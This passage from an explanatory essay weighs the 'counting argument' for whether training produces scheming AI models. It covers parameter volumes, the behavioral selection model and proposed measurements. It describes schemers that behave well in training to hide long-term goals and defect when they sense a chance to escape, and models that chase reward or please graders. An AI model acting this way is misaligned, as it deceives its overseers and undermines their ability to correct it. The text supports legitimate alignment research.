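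The agents in the previous section give this view some support. Probes found no separate record of the Craftax agent's current goal, and edits to the maze agent only changed where it seemed to locate the cheese. The HalfCheetah decoder has something like a goal slot, but only because its designers trained it on many codes. Carlsmith objects that people act on explicit goals, such as when they buy a plane ticket because they want to go to New York. If future models plan as well as people, calling their goals "just a description" may leave something out too. Whether a model has anything like a slot probably depends on how varied its tasks are, and having a slot would still not make the goals that could fill it equally likely.

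### Functions or parameter settings?

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whose earlier work Carlsmith cites as an example of the counting argument, replied in the comments on the essay that the parody counts the wrong things. He agrees that counting functions is unsound, but argues that we should count algorithms or parameter settings instead, and that the argument then no longer predicts overfitting.

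His example is a set of points on a straight line. Programs that compute the line can outnumber those that memorize the points, even though there seems to be only one way to learn the line and many ways to memorize the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. Suppose the learner is a program of exactly 1,000 bits, the line takes 50 bits, and a table of the points takes 800. The 950 bits left over after the line can take any values, so 2^950 programs compute it. A program that starts with the table has only 200 bits left, so there are at most 2^200 such programs, whatever they do on other inputs. The line programs therefore outnumber the table programs by a factor of at least 2^750.

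This is another form of the bias towards short programs described earlier, and some readers of the essay conclude that counting and simplicity arguments are two versions of the same argument. Neural networks are not random programs, however. Hubinger says he would be happy to count over the actual parameter space of networks, but that nobody understands it well enough to do so.

Turner, who had read a draft of the essay, made the related point that many parameter settings give the same behaviour, so counting functions leaves out how many settings produce each one. He thought the draft had explained this mistake more clearly than the published version, which attributes the mistake to indifference reasoning in general. He agreed with Hubinger about parameter space.

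Belrose and Pope attacked the count over functions because they considered it the strongest version of the argument. It is at least clear why someone might think there are more schemers than saints when counting functions or goals. They find the argument much weaker for parameters, programs or circuits. The claim that more parameter settings produce schemers than saints is empirical and could easily be false, and nobody in the discussion offered evidence for it.

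Belrose also objected to the word "counting". She argued that each parameter setting should be weighted by its probability at initialization, which does not require the principle of indifference. She suggested Gaussian processes, which describe very wide random networks, as a prior that researchers can calculate with. Hubinger welcomed the suggestion but noted how hard it is to get from such low-level properties to something like deception, and nobody produced the calculation.

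### Counts and volumes in a toy case

Suppose 1,000 complex functions fit the training data, each with a volume of 10^−9, and one simple function also fits, with a volume of 10^−4. The complex functions make up 99.9% of the solutions by count, but their total volume is only 10^−6, so if we draw random parameters until they fit, we get the simple function 99% of the time. If the complex functions are the schemers, switching from counts to volumes cuts the probability of getting a schemer from 99.9% to 1%.

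With other volumes, the same correction can leave schemers as likely as the count implied, or make them even more likely:

| Volume of each of 1,000 schemers | Volume of the one non-schemer | Chance of a schemer by count | Chance of a schemer by volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−9 | 10^−4 | 99.9% | 1% |
| 10^−7 | 10^−4 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 10^−4 | 10^−9 | 99.9% | 99.999999% |

The actual volumes of parameter space depend on how simple a schemer is as a whole network. Carlsmith grants that a schemer can have a simpler goal, because so many goals would lead a model to scheme, but he doubts that this makes the network much simpler. Any capable model needs concepts such as honesty, human values and reward, so a simpler goal simplifies only the part that points to one of them. A schemer also needs extra machinery to work out how behaving well in training serves its goal.

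The result is sensitive to how many bits the machinery for scheming takes. Suppose it takes 30 bits to point to the intended goal but only 10 to point to some long-term goal, and that each extra bit halves the volume. Schemers then have about a million times more volume than non-schemers. If the machinery for scheming takes another 40 bits, non-schemers have about a million times more. One reader of the essay argues that a powerful AI would be able to plan and deceive anyway, in which case the machinery might add almost no bits.

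Belrose and Pope think that the known biases of real networks count against scheming. Networks favour functions that change little when the input changes, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. This is a reasonable point, but useful language models also have to respond sharply to small differences, such as a "not" in an instruction.

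Even exact volumes at initialization would not be enough for a forecast, because the volume hypothesis holds at best roughly and the optimizer could easily override a 100-to-1 difference in volume. Carlsmith also considers a local version of the count, which uses the volume around the current weights. If schemer-like goals are so common that one is always nearby, then once a model understands its training, SGD might raise its reward most easily by making it a schemer. But early training has probably already brought the model close to the intended goal or to reward-seeking, so those may be nearby as well.

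### Equal fitness and implicit priors

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat the count as one consideration among several. They describe a network as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to reinforce it. They draw this as a chain of causes: actions bring reward, reward brings influence over what the model does in deployment (its use after training), and that influence has long-run consequences. Three kinds of motivation can do equally well under such selection:

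- Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or something that closely causes it, such as reward.
- Schemers want a consequence of that influence, such as more paperclips in the long run.
- Kludges are mixtures of narrower motivations, such as passing the tests in coding tasks and pleasing an automatic grader in conversations, that together produce the most rewarded behaviour.

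If the reward is flawed, the motivations that developers intend will score slightly lower than these, because breaking instructions will sometimes be rewarded more than following them.

Since selection does not separate the three kinds, the result depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors. The term covers everything else that makes one motivation more likely than another:

| Consideration | Which motivations it favours |
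|---|---|
| Many different long-term goals lead to scheming | Schemers over fitness-seekers |
| One general motivation may need fewer parameters than many narrow ones | Schemers and fitness-seekers over kludges |
| Reasoning from a distant goal takes time | Kludges over fitness-seekers, and fitness-seekers over schemers |
| Training may remove reasoning that it never uses | Fitness-seekers over schemers |
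| Models learn from human text and from descriptions of how they should behave | Intended motivations |

They don't say how large any of these effects is. They also expect real models to fall short of the most rewarded behaviour, partly because models never try some of the tricks that would earn more reward during training. Many current models finish reinforcement learning without discovering certain ways to cheat, so their behaviour stays closer to what pretraining produced.

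In January 2026, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* divided the first category further. A model might want reward for the whole episode, want only the credit that its current action receives, or want to be deployed whatever the reward. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode, and the first two motivations then lead to identical behaviour. Dividing the category also makes the count less clear, because reward becomes one of a family of goals to compare with the countless long-term goals, and the size of that family depends on how finely we divide it.

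Redwood Research also explains why training might remove scheming. A schemer has to keep checking whether seeking reward still serves its long-term goal. If it always does during training, the check never affects the schemer's behaviour and may disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. This is plausible, but something else, such as weight decay or interference from other learning, would have to remove the check. As with the mouse's unused inputs, plain gradient training doesn't change weights with a zero gradient.

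Geodesic's toy model showed how starting probabilities decide between equally rewarded motives. Geodesic also suggests another pressure against scheming. If a schemer sometimes defects during training, its motive accounts for the rewarded actions slightly less well than an honest motive does, so the honest motive could gain on the scheming one even if it started out much less probable. A schemer that never defects in training would not have this disadvantage.

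One acknowledged limit of the behavioral selection model is that a single diagram of causes can't predict much if each update depends heavily on what the AI has already learned. Mallen has since written that the model also leaves out how AIs might change their own motivations by reflecting on them, which he thinks could matter most.

### What would have to be measured

The missing quantity is the probability that a given training process produces each kind of motivation, among results that fit the training equally well. The direct way to measure it is to repeat the training and examine the resulting models. This might not take many runs. If a quarter of independent runs produced schemers, eleven runs would have about a 96% chance of producing at least one. Carlsmith's 25% is a degree of confidence, so it need not mean that a quarter of runs would produce schemers. Training a leading model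 eleven times would be very expensive, but a bigger problem is that nobody can reliably tell which of the resulting models are schemers.

As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that only aims to please the grader acts exactly like one that shares the developers' aim. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) therefore fine-tunes a model on synthetic documents that change its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so that the two motives call for different actions. This can help identify models that seek reward, but it does not show whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a step towards power. The counting argument is partly about that difference.

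An "honest test" could in principle separate models that want reward for its own sake from schemers. Developers truthfully offer a model control over its own reward in a sealed setting. A model that wants reward for its own sake should accept, while a schemer should decline so as not to give itself away. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that in practice, nearly any interaction with one large model, especially if it touched on reward, set off very long reasoning about what the testers wanted it to think, and that almost any interpretation of its motives remained possible.

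Researchers could also use Scherlis and Belrose's method to compare the volume of a schemer's neighbourhood with that of an equally successful non-schemer. They would first need a confirmed example of each, and a schemer built on purpose might be quite unlike one that arose by itself. The method also gives only lower bounds, for one neighbourhood at a time, while a goal such as "more paperclips" could correspond to very many functions spread across parameter space. For a model that starts from pretrained weights, the comparison should weight parameters by their closeness to those weights instead of by their probability at initialization.

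*Physics of RL* proposes starting with small experiments. Researchers would train language models to reason about reward at a chosen rate, and build tasks on which such reasoning helps by a known amount. They would then measure how quickly the skill improves and how well it transfers to other tasks, and check whether simple equations predict the results. If the equations did, researchers could look for the same quantities in large training runs, which mix too many factors to test the assumptions one by one. Barzdukas and colleagues took an early step with their Alice and Bob experiment, but they put both characters into the model themselves. In an ordinary large model, researchers would first have to find out which motivations the model has before measuring how often each is active.
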